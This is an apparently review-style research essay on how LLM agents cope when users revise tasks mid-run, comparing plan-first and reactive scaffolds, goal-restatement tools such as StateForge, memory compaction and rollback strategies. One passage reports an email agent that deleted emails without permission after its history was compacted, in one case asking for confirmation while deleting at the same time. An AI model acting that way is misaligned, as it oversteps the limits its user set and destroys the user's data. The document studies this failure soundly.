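A stale plan can only do harm if it affects what the agent does. In a common hybrid design, a planner writes a plan and passes it to a ReAct agent as extra text. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that nothing in this setup forces the agent to follow the plan, and that a successful result doesn't show whether it did.

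An executor that largely ignores its plan may avoid following an outdated one, but it won't benefit much from a corrected one either. This complicates the comparison between plan-first and step-by-step agents, because revising the plan could control every later action in one product described as plan-first and change almost nothing in another.

In *ReCAP* (2025), a planning method unrelated to the similarly named RECAP, the scaffold adds the remaining steps back into the model's context after each subtask. This should help an agent on a long task remember what is left to do. But if the user changes the task and the scaffold doesn't update the list, "find a hotel for the night of the 12th" could appear again below the user's request for an overnight flight. Whether models would then favour the old goal is untested, but it's plausible because they tend to put extra weight on the last part of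 a conversation.

### The case for each design

Advocates of planning first argue that an agent that decides step by step has no overall view. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for running control systems such as those of particle accelerators, defends its plan-first design by arguing that such an agent can lose track of the objective, miss dependencies between steps, and give people few chances to intervene before it does something with serious consequences. Osprey writes the complete plan before it uses any tool, and operators can then approve, edit or reject each step.

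A written plan makes it easier to find assumptions that no longer hold after the user revises the task. A user can see the hotel step in a five-step travel plan and delete it. An agent that decides step by step might have recorded the same assumption only in a thought from twenty actions ago, or not at all. A plan is also a finite list, so the scaffold can require the model to check each step against the new request. These advantages depend on the user or the model checking the plan. If neither does, an outdated assumption in the plan is probably more dangerous than the same assumption in an old thought, because the scaffold will eventually carry out the step based on it.

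The argument for reactive agents is that they choose their next step after every result, so they have no separate component that can miss the user's message and no remaining steps for the scaffold to hand out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends them for exploratory tasks in which each result determines the next step, and calls plans "brittle" because an early failure may invalidate all the later steps.

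Responding quickly to a revision may matter less than it seems, however. In DynaRev, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran all five models in the same browser scaffold and had a judge record whether each agent adjusted its behavior right after a revision. Gemini 3.8 Flash satisfied an average of 72.0 percent of the requirements in revisions it responded to at once, and 69.6 percent in those it did not. The gap was widest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 58.7 versus 46.5 percent. Agents that adjusted promptly still often left requirements unmet, and some that did not adjust promptly met them later.

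Hybrid agents usually make a general plan and run a ReAct loop within each step. *GeoAgentBench* proposes one for mapping and spatial analysis, on the grounds that pure ReAct agents drift or get stuck in loops, while agents with a rigid plan can't recover from errors such as mismatched coordinates. A hybrid can lose a user's revision between steps. The loop within step 3 can follow the revision, but the next loop starts from the plan, which may not include it.

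Much of the evidence behind these arguments comes from tasks in which a tool fails or the environment turns out differently than expected. Those results don't show how well agents adapt when the user revises the task. A mismatched coordinate produces an error that a reactive agent can respond to, but an agent that follows an outdated step to book a hotel can complete the booking without getting an error.

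### The nearest experiments

InterruptBench and DynaRev test revisions directly, but each uses one scaffold for every model. Zou and colleagues ran all six of their models in a web scaffold called WebAgent-R1, with the same prompts, tools and action limits. That is a sensible way to compare models, but we can't tell from the results how a different scaffold would have performed.

*ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering this question because it compares a plan-first phone agent, built for tasks whose requirements change, with two other agents. The plan-first agent, also called ReInAgent, has one component that handles information from the user, another that plans and acts, and a third that checks the results. All three use GPT-4o.

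Before acting, ReInAgent turns the request into "slots", named fields such as the delivery address or the price limit, and writes a list of subtasks. In one test, a user wants a taro milk tea for no more than 15 yuan. The agent finds that the drink costs more and asks the user what to do. It then replaces the old value in the slot with the new one and updates the task wording and the subtask list. Updating the plan along with the goal addresses the risk that one part of the agent uses the revised request while another still uses the old one.

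ReInAgent completed 70 percent of its tasks without special knowledge of the apps, compared with 48 percent for AppAgent, an earlier agent. With notes on how the apps worked, ReInAgent completed 82 percent (74 of 90 attempts), compared with 57 percent for Mobile-Agent-v2 with the same notes.

It's impossible to tell how much of this advantage comes from updating the plan. ReInAgent could ask the user for missing information, while the other agents were designed to work on their own, so on some tasks they had to guess what ReInAgent was told. The checking component also contributed a lot. When Jia and colleagues removed its review of each action, success fell 18 points, from 82 to 64 percent, compared with ReInAgent's 25-point lead over Mobile-Agent-v2. They did not test a version that updates the slots but not the list of subtasks, which would have isolated the effect of updating the plan.

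The revisions were also easier to handle than most because they were answers to ReInAgent's own questions and came after it had found the conflict and stopped. When a user interrupts an agent in the middle of a form, the agent hasn't already paused or identified what the new instruction conflicts with.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does include interruptions of that kind. It tests agents on desktop programs such as image editors and 3D modelling software, and 152 of its 538 tasks involve messages from a simulated user. These messages can arrive when the agent asks a question, when it declares the work finished, or after a set number of steps.

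GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 did best on tasks in which the user corrected a result, and worse when the user interrupted the work. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are better at "bounded local edits" than at keeping track of their progress and repairing a plan after a disruption. If they are right, an explicit plan might reduce this weakness or make it worse.

The comparison between corrections and interruptions is too loose to show whether planning first helps or hurts, or even to establish that agents are weaker at one than the other. There were only 17 correction tasks and 21 interruption tasks, so one extra success moves the interruption score by almost five points. The tasks also differ in kind. In a correction, the user tells the agent concretely what to change in something it has already made or tried to make, while an interruption arrives after a fixed number of steps,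 wherever the agent is in the task. Wang and colleagues discuss repairing a plan, but they did not compare agents with and without a plan.

Agents did worst when the request left out something they needed to ask about. They usually went ahead on a guess, which Wang and colleagues describe as over-commitment to the guess. This resembles the premature answers in conversation experiments and suggests that an agent can commit to an early interpretation without writing a plan.

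### How a message reaches a working agent

The effect of a revision also depends on when the scaffold delivers it. A scaffold can hold the revision until the agent finishes, insert it before the model's next decision, or stop the run and restart from that point. If a plan-first product and a reactive one adapt differently, the cause may be how each delivers revisions rather than whether it plans first.

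DeskCraft's scaffold for Kimi holds the user's message in a buffer, then adds it to the prompt at the next model call as a new update with the highest priority. The message also joins the interaction history and becomes the active instruction. In tasks where the agent may need to ask questions, the prompt also includes an instruction to take in any changed requirement and "continue from the current desktop state". The model receives the revision within one action, but the filter, the form and any list of remaining steps stay as they were until the model changes them.

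Other scaffolds pause at fixed points. Osprey uses a feature of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, to halt while an operator reviews the plan. Zhai and colleagues note that the agent initiates such pauses to ask for approval. The pauses help a user who spots a problem before the plan runs, but are less help to one who realizes during step 3 that an overnight flight would be better.

Some coding agents, such as Codex, keep their earlier actions and the results when the user sends another message. Zhai and colleagues therefore overstate the loss, at least for these agents, when they argue that users of current designs must either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt and lose all progress.

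None of these methods updates a plan automatically. If a coding agent keeps a to-do list, the old entries stay in place after a new message until the model edits them or the scaffold requires it to. An agent told to "use PostgreSQL instead of SQLite" may change the file it is working on and later reach an entry about backing up the SQLite file. Watching how a product's list changes after a revision is a better way to judge how well it handles changed instructions than knowing that it has a list.

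### An experiment that would settle it

The comparison needs two scaffolds, one that plans first and one that decides step by step, and two versions of each task. In the first version, the agent gets the final requirements at the start. In the second, it starts with a different goal, which the user changes partway through to match those requirements. Both versions use the same grader, and every task goes through all four combinations of scaffold and version with the same model, tools and budget.

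Let $S$ be the success rate, with $P$ for plan-first, $R$ for reactive, and the words "fresh" and "revised" for the two versions. The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the difference between the losses that the two designs suffer:

$$I = (S_{P,\text{fresh}} - S_{P,\text{revised}}) - (S_{R,\text{fresh}} - S_{R,\text{revised}})$$

If $I$ is positive, revisions cost the plan-first agent more. Comparing only the revised runs would be misleading, because one design may simply be better at the tasks. Here is an invented example:

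| Design | Fresh run (%) | Revised run (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Plan-first | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The plan-first agent completes more of the revised tasks, so a user should probably choose it. But it also loses five points more than the step-by-step agent when the goal changes, so its plan may make adapting harder. An experiment without the fresh runs could support only the first finding.

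An interaction of this size is hard to detect. With 165 tasks, as in InterruptBench, and one run per task in each combination, the 95 percent interval around $I$ extends about 15 points in either direction. This assumes that the agents succeed about half the time and that the four results for each task are independent. Ten runs per combination would narrow the interval to about 5 points in either direction for the same set of tasks. Results do vary between runs in practice. On a sample of DeskCraft's interactive tasks, Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 27.0 percent of the time in a single run, but it succeeded at least once in six runs on 38.8 percent of the tasks.

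Writing a plan uses tokens, so the type of limit placed on the agents could affect the result. An equal limit on actions ignores the tokens used for planning, while an equal limit on tokens leaves the plan-first agent with fewer for acting. Running the experiment under both limits would show whether the choice matters. The fresh runs could also include a neutral message at the point where the revision would arrive, so that any harm from the interruption itself isn't attributed to the new goal.

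A test comparing plan-first and step-by-step agents should send the user's revision when each agent reaches a given milestone, as in DynaRev. If the revision came after a fixed number of actions instead, a plan-first agent that had taken a more direct route might already have booked a flight, for example, when the step-by-step agent had not.

Researchers would also have to record whether the executor followed the plan. Otherwise, an interaction near zero could mean either that plans do no harm after a revision or that the executor ignored the plan, so the experiment compared two reactive agents.

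A useful experiment would test two versions of the plan-first agent. In one, the planner would receive the user's revision immediately, and in the other, it would run again only after a step failed. The executor would get the user's message in both. If performance dropped much more in the second version, the harm would come from the outdated plan, and scaffold designers could fix it without giving up planning. If performance dropped equally in both, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as the old request in the conversation or the half-completed form.

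## Does restating the current goal remove the influence of the old one?

Restating the current goal after a user changes the task usually helps, but the model rarely performs as well as it would in a fresh run. Part of the loss comes from uncertainty about which requirements still apply, and an accurate restatement can fix that. Much of the rest seems to remain as long as the old dialogue stays in the model's context.

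### What a summary keeps

Many scaffolds already restate the task, in a sense, when they summarize a conversation that is nearing the model's context limit. But a summary can keep both an old instruction and its replacement. Suppose the flight conversation is summarized as "The user asked for a daytime flight and later mentioned an overnight one. The 9:15 looked best." This is accurate, but the model still has to work out which kind of flight to book.

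The instructions for writing such summaries may not address this. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a compaction prompt from Codex. The prompt lists what to include: progress, key decisions, "important context, constraints, or user preferences", and the remaining steps. It does not list constraints the user has replaced or withdrawn. Codex then introduces the summary with an instruction for the next model to build on the existing work and avoid duplicating it, which is good advice unless a revision has made that work obsolete.

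Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested two systems that compress the conversation history on 125 medium-difficulty dialogues from IntentFlux, their benchmark of changing requests. Neither system made a clear difference to the scores of Qwen3.5-122B, the model that wrote the answers. It averaged 0.354 with Deep Agents, which keeps a rolling summary, and 0.392 with OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two phases, compared with 0.367 without either system.

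The two systems may not have had much to compress in this test. In the revised dialogues used as the comparison for the length control, the user's messages averaged about 14,600 characters, which is only a few thousand tokens. Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not say how often either system compressed anything.

Summaries can also lose requirements that are still in force. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted standing instructions, such as a rule to show drafts before sending them, into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tested, mostly with open models, kept 17 percent of these instructions on average.

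More recent models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They point out that an agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but the user's instructions may exist only in the conversation.

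This imbalance could favour an old request. If the user cancels a half-built feature and the summary leaves that out, the agent will still find the feature's code on disk, with no sign that the user no longer wants it. Salle and colleagues did not test this case.

### Computing the active goal

Instead of shortening the conversation, a scaffold can apply each revision to a list of requirements. It can also record the conclusions the agent has drawn and which requirements they depend on. Here is how that could work for the flight request:

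| The user writes | Operation | Requirements afterwards | Conclusions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | None | Los Angeles to Boston, 12 May, under $400, daytime | Hotel needed on the 12th (depends on "12 May" and "daytime") |
| "Nonstop flights only." | Add "nonstop" | Los Angeles to Boston, 12 May, under $400, daytime, nonstop | Hotel needed on the 12th; rule out an airline that always stops in Denver (depends on "nonstop") |
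| "Make it an overnight flight instead." | Replace "daytime" with "overnight" | Los Angeles to Boston, 12 May, under $400, overnight, nonstop | Rule out the airline that stops in Denver |
| "A stop is fine after all." | Delete "nonstop" | Los Angeles to Boston, 12 May, under $400, overnight | None |

After the last message, the agent can consider the airline again. If the scaffold had deleted only the word "nonstop", the agent might have kept excluding that airline for a reason that no longer applied.

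A list of standing instructions works only if outdated ones can be removed. Wang and colleagues built a system in which a small model reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to a separate list. The scaffold attaches this list to every summary, which raised the share of instructions that survived to between 90 and 95 percent. However, the model only adds instructions that aren't already on the list, and Wang and colleagues describe no step for deleting or replacing one. If a user first says "ask before deleting emails" and later says "from now on, delete them without asking", both instructions could end up on the list.

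### StateForge

StateForge, the scaffold that Zhang, Cao and colleagues built, does include deletion and replacement. It works in four steps:

1. After each user message, a model called the tracker updates the list of active requirements.
2. The tracker keeps stated requirements separate from conclusions that follow from them. When it deletes or replaces a requirement, it also removes the conclusions that depended on it.
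3. The scaffold inserts the list between the earlier dialogue and the user's newest message. This leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the server can reuse its computation, and puts the list close to where the model starts its answer.
4. A second tracker records output conventions. A final check compares the answer with these conventions and can make the model write it again.

The final check covers only the output conventions, so a correctly formatted answer that follows a requirement the user has since replaced would pass. The old dialogue also stays in the model's context. If the model wrote "hotel needed on the 12th" in an earlier reply, StateForge can remove that conclusion from its list, but the model can still read it.

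These are the average scores for Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 tasks:

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Revised dialogue, compressed by Deep Agents | 0.354 |
| Revised dialogue without help | 0.367 |
| Revised dialogue, compressed by OpenHarness | 0.392 |
| Revised dialogue with StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Revised dialogue with the true final goal | 0.549 |
| Final task in one message (fresh run) | 0.778 |

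StateForge scored 0.100 higher than the dialogue alone, with a 95 percent interval from 0.030 to 0.171. The number of tasks with full credit rose from 33 to 46. The improvement is real for this model, but its size is uncertain because StateForge averaged only 0.428 when the researchers reran it for a later comparison.

### When the model has the exact goal

The gap between the revised dialogue and the fresh run was 0.411. StateForge closed about a quarter of it, and restating the true final goal closed 44 percent. The 0.082 difference between those two conditions is an estimate of the effect of the tracker's mistakes.

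Mistakes in the list cannot explain the remaining loss of 0.229. Something in the old dialogue probably caused some of it, but the goal's wording and layout also differed from those in the fresh run, so the dialogue may not account for all of it.

Tack and colleagues found a similar pattern in database tasks. Restating the exact current goal at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy after two task switches from 65 to 75 percent, still short of the 80 percent it reached from a single message. A simpler reminder to reread the conversation carefully also helped, which suggests the model had sometimes missed information that was already in the conversation.

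Restating the goal recovered two thirds of the loss here, a larger share than in IntentFlux. Timing may be one reason. Tack and colleagues restated the goal throughout the conversation, so the model may have written fewer mistaken answers along the way. Zhang, Cao and colleagues supplied the true goal only before the final answer, when any mistakes were already in the text. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show whether timing mattered.

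In one experiment with live tools, restating the goal eliminated the measured drop in performance. Zhang, Cao and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B attempt 100 tasks, such as deliveries and travel bookings, in a simulated environment. Its average partial-credit score was 0.697 with a fixed goal and 0.594 after revisions. The score rose to 0.720 when the simulated user restated the final goal at the end of the conversation.

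That result is less conclusive than it looks, because agents earned full credit on 19 percent of tasks in all three conditions. When the researchers supplied the true final goal directly, full credit rose to 31 percent and the average score to 0.764, both higher than with a fixed goal. Supplying the goal must therefore have helped with something besides the revisions, perhaps by making the request easier to interpret.

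An agent may also break a rule that the user has just restated. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the user told an email agent to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before its history was compacted, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced this to 13. In one of those 13 sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The user never changed the rule, so an old goal did not cause these deletions.

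If the old dialogue is still harmful, a scaffold could move the computed goal into a new conversation. This is easiest when there is no earlier work worth keeping. An accurate list of requirements would also matter more, because the model could no longer find a missing one in the old dialogue.

### Is a structured list better than a recap?

StateForge uses extra model calls, so some of its benefit might come from having a model reread the conversation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues therefore compared it with two ordinary recaps that used the same number of model calls and token budget. They also tested StateForge without its final check.

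| What the model received with the dialogue | Average score | Difference from full StateForge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| StateForge without the final check | 0.393 | −0.035 (−0.101 to 0.030) |
| Generic recap | 0.403 | −0.025 (−0.100 to 0.048) |
| Neutral recap | 0.441 | 0.013 (−0.060 to 0.087) |
| Full StateForge | 0.428 | not applicable |
| True final goal | 0.551 | 0.123 (0.044 to 0.202) |

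StateForge scored slightly lower than one recap and slightly higher than the other, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that separating requirements from conclusions, or removing the conclusions that depend on a deleted item, works better than a good recap. It was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either approach.

Without the final check, the score was only 0.026 above the 0.367 the model had scored earlier without help. The two scores come from different runs, so the difference is a rough estimate at best. But some of StateForge's improvement may come from correcting the output format, which has little to do with the old goal.

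A more accurate list would still help, since providing the true final goal produced clearly higher scores than StateForge did. A poor list can be worse than none. With an untrained 2-billion-parameter tracker, the 122-billion-parameter model averaged 0.156, less than half its score without help. With a 9-billion-parameter tracker it scored 0.399, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.428 it scored with a tracker as large as itself. The tracker can therefore be much smaller than the main model, but it has to be good enough to avoid giving that model a wrong list.

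### Training models to track the goal

Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried two ways to train this skill, using 502 tasks that did not overlap with the test set. First, they trained the 2-billion-parameter tracker by on-policy distillation and left the main model unchanged. In this method, a small model produces its own outputs and learns from a larger model's assessment of them, so it practises on its own mistakes. One round raised the average score from 0.266 to 0.445, about the same as with the largest tracker.

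The starting score of 0.266 doesn't match the 0.156 for an untrained tracker of the same size. According to an appendix, the training experiment used a different evaluation protocol. This may explain the discrepancy, but it also makes the comparison with the largest tracker less certain.

The second method removes the separate tracker and trains the agent on examples in which a teacher model explicitly reasons through the changes to the requirements. This training raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's average score on revised tasks from 0.296 to 0.461, but lowered its average on tasks given in a single message from 0.745 to 0.718.

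This would probably be a good trade for users who often change their minds. The trained agent still scored 0.257 lower on revised tasks than on single-message ones, but the gap was 0.449 before training. The gap shrank mostly because the agent handled the dialogues better, and to a small extent because its single-message score fell. It is unclear whether the agent learned to discard requirements the user had replaced or became better at collecting details from a long conversation.

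### Facts that change between sessions

StateForge leaves the old dialogue in view. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested an agent that couldn't see the old dialogue and had to rely on its own notes. The agent read past chat sessions one at a time. After each one, it rewrote its notes in at most 300 characters. It then answered a question about a fact that had changed, such as where someone now lived.

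GPT-5.4 answered 92 percent of 78 questions correctly when it could see all the sessions, and 77 percent when it worked from its notes. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 82 to 63 percent. So removing the old conversation doesn't solve the problem if the agent's notes don't preserve the current value.

Some of the drop may be ordinary forgetting rather than anchoring. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. It had lost the new value, and its answer shows no sign that it was using the old one. Patel does not count how often the agent gave an outdated value, and reports no comparison with facts that never changed.

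More space for notes did not help in a smaller test. On 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68 to 28 percent when the history grew from about two sessions to 48, most of them irrelevant. Accuracy stayed at 28 percent when the agent had more space for notes, about 7,150 characters. With the extra space, the agent got four more questions right but four others wrong, though a test this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

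Patel also built a training environment with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{current}} + \lambda r_{\text{stale}}$$

where $r_{\text{current}}$ is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if the answer asserts an outdated value and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on invented conversations and then answered questions about the real ones. It went from 7 correct answers out of 78 to 13, or from 9.0 to 16.7 percent.

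That gain comes from a single training run and amounts to six questions. The run rewarded only current values and did not use the penalty for outdated ones. The model may have learned to keep more of what it read, without preferring the newest version.

### Outdated constraints that the agent doesn't check

An agent may inherit notes that don't reflect a later change. If an earlier agent recorded "do not use this discount again" and someone has since lifted the ban, restating the current task will not reveal that. The agent has to look up the source of the note.

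*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied this with a simulated business. Each agent inherited six short memories and could check the source records of two before choosing an action. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and was not to be used again. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn this prohibition, but the memory had not changed. The agent would see the newer record only if it used one of its checks on that memory.

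Agents checked the memory in about one episode in five, less often than the one in three expected from picking two memories at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the negative result and the prohibition with neutral text, agents checked it about two thirds of the time. They may have treated the prohibition as settled, but the experiment does not show why their behavior changed.

Agents followed the outdated prohibition in 116 of 150 episodes. Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two checks to the relevant record, which raised the number of decisions consistent with that record from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a later test on ten other models, the number rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

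So agents nearly always used the correction once they had read it. This is a much easier case than an IntentFlux dialogue, because the archive contains one clear correction, marked as current. The agents' difficulty was finding the correction, but redirecting the check is not a practical remedy, because it relied on the experimenter already knowing which memory was out of date.

A more practical remedy was a one-sentence rule telling agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the actions they were considering. In a version with three such memories, only one of them outdated, the rule raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. A rule to check the oldest memories made no difference, and showing the date of each memory's newest source record did not clearly help.

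The one-sentence rule worked in a favourable setting, because the outdated constraint applied to the most tempting action and there were only three constraints to choose from. An agent with dozens of constraints could use both checks on constraints that still apply. Agents were also much less likely to miss the correction when they had more checks. Without the rule, they looked up the relevant record in 17 percent of episodes with two checks and 89 percent with four.

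## How much earlier work should an agent keep after a change?

After the user changes the task, an agent can continue from where it is, go back to an earlier point, or start again. Keeping more work leaves less to redo, but more of what it keeps may still follow an old requirement. The few experiments on this choice mostly favour keeping a large part of the work, though their designs may make starting again look worse than it is.

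The flight agent was filling in a form for the 9:15 when the user asked for an overnight flight. It could edit the form, go back to the search results it had before filtering for morning departures, or open a new browser and start over. The scaffold can also handle the text and the browser separately, for example by deleting the record of earlier steps but leaving the current page open.

### Repairing a plan or writing a new one

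Researchers studied this choice long before language models, using programs that search for a sequence of steps from a starting state to a goal. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved that, in the worst case, modifying an old plan is not guaranteed to be easier than making a new one.

Keeping as many old steps as possible can be harder than planning from scratch, because the planner has to work out which steps to keep as well as how to reach the goal. For some kinds of problem, a program can quickly tell whether a plan exists, but deciding whether any plan keeps a given number of old steps is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. This is true even when the new goal differs from the old one in a single condition. Nebel and Koehler therefore recommend insisting on old steps only when the steps themselves matter, for instance because the agent has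 made commitments that it should respect after a user changes the request.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary cases can be easier. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared a program that repairs plans with replanning from scratch. They use "stability", a term they took from control theory according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), to mean how similar the new plan is to the old one. The repaired plans were more stable, and the program could produce them more efficiently.

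Both works give a changed goal as a reason to revise a plan, so Zhai and colleagues are wrong to cite them as research on fixed goals in a changing world.

Reusing earlier steps is safer in classical planning than in a language-model agent, because the planner checks the repaired plan against a formal statement of the new goal. An old step may be wasteful, but it can't make the plan miss the goal. A language-model agent that keeps an old step such as "find a hotel for the night of the 12th" may never check its plan against the new goal.

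### Six strategies on the same web tasks

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used a subset of DynaRev's tasks to test how much earlier work an agent should keep. After each revision, the scaffold could combine the user's instructions into one request, clear the record of earlier steps, or reset the browser. The researchers tried six combinations of these options with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, leaving out those that reset the browser but kept a record of the pages it had shown.

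| Instructions | Record of earlier steps | Browser | Average share of requirements met | Actions | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept | 0.647 | 50.3 | 806.7 |
| Rewritten | Kept | Kept | 0.718 | 44.9 | 658.8 |
| Original | Cleared | Kept | 0.648 | 53.6 | 667.2 |
| Rewritten | Cleared | Kept | 0.663 | 52.8 | 673.4 |
| Original | Cleared | Reset | 0.586 | 59.7 | 691.7 |
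| Rewritten | Cleared | Reset | 0.525 | 61.5 | 843.6 |

The agent did best with rewritten instructions and everything else left in place. It also used fewer actions and tokens than with the original instructions. This strategy replaces the accumulated messages with a single request, whereas StateForge adds a list of requirements to the old dialogue.

Clearing the record of old actions without rewriting the instructions made almost no difference to the score. If those actions had been the main reason the agent kept pursuing the old goal, removing them should have raised the score. But clearing the record also removed useful facts, such as prices the agent had already seen, and that loss could have offset a benefit. With rewritten instructions, clearing the record lowered the score from 0.718 to 0.663, so the record apparently helped more than it hurt once the agent had a clear goal.

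Under every strategy that kept the record, the agent saw the full contents of only the five most recent pages, plus a list of all its actions, so the result may not apply to an agent whose scaffold keeps everything.

Resetting the browser lowered the score by 0.062 with the original instructions and by 0.138 with rewritten ones, so keeping the pages open helped the agent more than any old requirements left on them hurt it. Some pages may still have preserved the old goal, as in the Randyland case, where the old route stayed on the screen.

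The step limit also put resets at a disadvantage. The agent had 100 actions for the whole task, including those it took before the revision. If it spent 40 on the opening request, it had 60 left after a reset to repeat the useful part and finish. Each further revision triggered another reset, and tasks in the full benchmark have about 2.2 revisions on average. In one failed run, the agent repeated earlier work until it ran out of actions.

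The 100-action limit is a fair penalty on restarts if the user is waiting for the result, but it makes it hard to tell whether an agent that restarts would follow the new goal more closely if it had enough time. Giving the agent another 100 actions after each revision would help show this. The limit can't explain every failure, because runs with resets averaged about 60 actions, so more than a third of them must have ended before reaching 100.

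Chance may explain some of the differences. Rewriting raised the score by 0.071 when the agent kept everything but lowered it by 0.061 after a reset, for no obvious reason. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error for this comparison. They also do not break down the results by type of revision, so part of the gain from rewriting could come from tasks where the revisions only added requirements and the agent had none to drop.

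### Going back to an earlier page

A web agent can also discard only its most recent steps. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides after every action whether to continue or return to any earlier step. If it goes back, the browser reloads the address saved at that step, and the scaffold deletes the later steps from the record.

On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Llama 3.3 70B completed 44.3 percent of tasks with this method and 38.1 percent without it. Qwen2.5-72B went from 49.6 to 51.9 percent, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Agents had to recover from a bad state, for example by pressing the back button several times, in 19 percent of cases without the method and 7 percent with it.

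The goal never changed in these tests, so they show only that returning to an earlier page helps agents recover from mistakes. If the user revised the task, the same method would let the flight agent reload the unfiltered search results and keep the cities and the date. But the agent would have to notice that it should go back, and a page of morning flights would show no error to prompt it.

Reloading an address also does not undo what the agent has done on the site. Zhang, Fang and colleagues say that payments and sent emails need separate handling.

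### What the agent can undo

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues start from this limit and divide an agent's actions into four classes, borrowing from methods that databases use to cancel long transactions.

| Class | How to undo it | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Searching for flights |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Saving a shortlist, which the agent can delete |
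| Compensable | No exact inverse, but the agent can make the result acceptable at some cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No acceptable remedy, or only at a prohibitive cost | Making a payment that has settled |

Suppose the agent has taken $n$ actions when the revision arrives and keeps only the first $k$. The cost of adapting is

$$\text{cost}(k) = C_{\text{comp}}(k) + C_{\text{waste}}(k)$$

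where $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of undoing or compensating for the later actions and $C_{\text{waste}}$ is the cost of the work thrown away. Designers can reduce the cost of undoing by having agents take irreversible steps as late as possible, or by giving them tools for cancelling.

To choose $k$, Zhai and colleagues propose going back to just before the earliest conflicting action. Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, works as follows:

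1. It goes through the compensable and irreversible actions in order and asks a model whether each still fits the revised request.
2. It stops at the earliest one that does not fit.
3. It undoes that action and everything after it, using cancellations and corrections where there is no exact inverse. Irreversible actions go to a separate fallback procedure.
4. It cuts the agent's text back to the same point and has the agent plan again.

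Suppose the flight agent had gone further than the form and taken these six actions before the user asked for an overnight flight:

| Action | Class | Does it fit the new request? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for flights on 12 May | Idempotent | Yes |
| 2. Save "morning departures" as a filter in the user's account | Reversible | No |
| 3. Save a shortlist of morning flights and a note that the user needs a hotel on the 12th | Reversible | No |
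| 4. Book the 9:15 | Compensable | No |
| 5. Register the user for a conference in Boston on 14 May | Compensable | Yes |
| 6. Email the itinerary to a colleague | Compensable | No |

The algorithm checks action 4 first, finds the conflict, and keeps actions 1 to 3. It then cancels the flight and the registration and sends the colleague a correction.

We can compare the possible rollback points by assuming a penalty of 30 units for cancelling the flight, 20 for cancelling the registration, and 1 for sending the correction. Reversing action 2 and reversing action 3 each add 1 unit, and every discarded action adds 1 unit for wasted work.

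| Actions kept | Cost of undoing | Work thrown away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 51 | 3 | 54 |
| 1 and 2 | 52 | 4 | 56 |
| 1 | 53 | 5 | 58 |
| None | 53 | 6 | 59 |

The algorithm's choice takes the fewest units of the four, but the agent will plan the overnight trip with the morning filter, the morning shortlist and the hotel note in place. Going back further would remove them but take 4 more units.

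The algorithm also cancels a registration that the user still wants. If the agent could undo actions 2, 3, 4 and 6 but keep the registration, the total would be 37 units, and no outdated work would remain in the world. The scaffold would also have to remove those four actions, and the conclusions based on them, from the text. Zhai and colleagues do not consider this option because in their model the agent always keeps an unbroken run of actions from the start.

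### Is the rollback point optimal?

Zhai and colleagues prove that their rollback point is optimal. Going back less far would keep a conflicting action, and going back further would undo and waste more work.

The proof assumes that the kept actions fit the new request as long as every compensable or irreversible action among them does. It therefore treats reversible edits, and reasoning based on the old request, as harmless. Zhai and colleagues defend this by arguing that the model can redo its reasoning from the remaining text, and that the compatibility check will account for any relevant information from earlier searches. But the algorithm runs that check only on compensable and irreversible actions, and the remaining text may contain the hotel note.

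This weakness matters most in the original example, where the agent has only searched, filtered and started to fill in a form. None of those actions is hard to undo, so the algorithm detects no conflict and keeps everything. The agent is left with the same outdated text and filtered page as if it had continued the original task.

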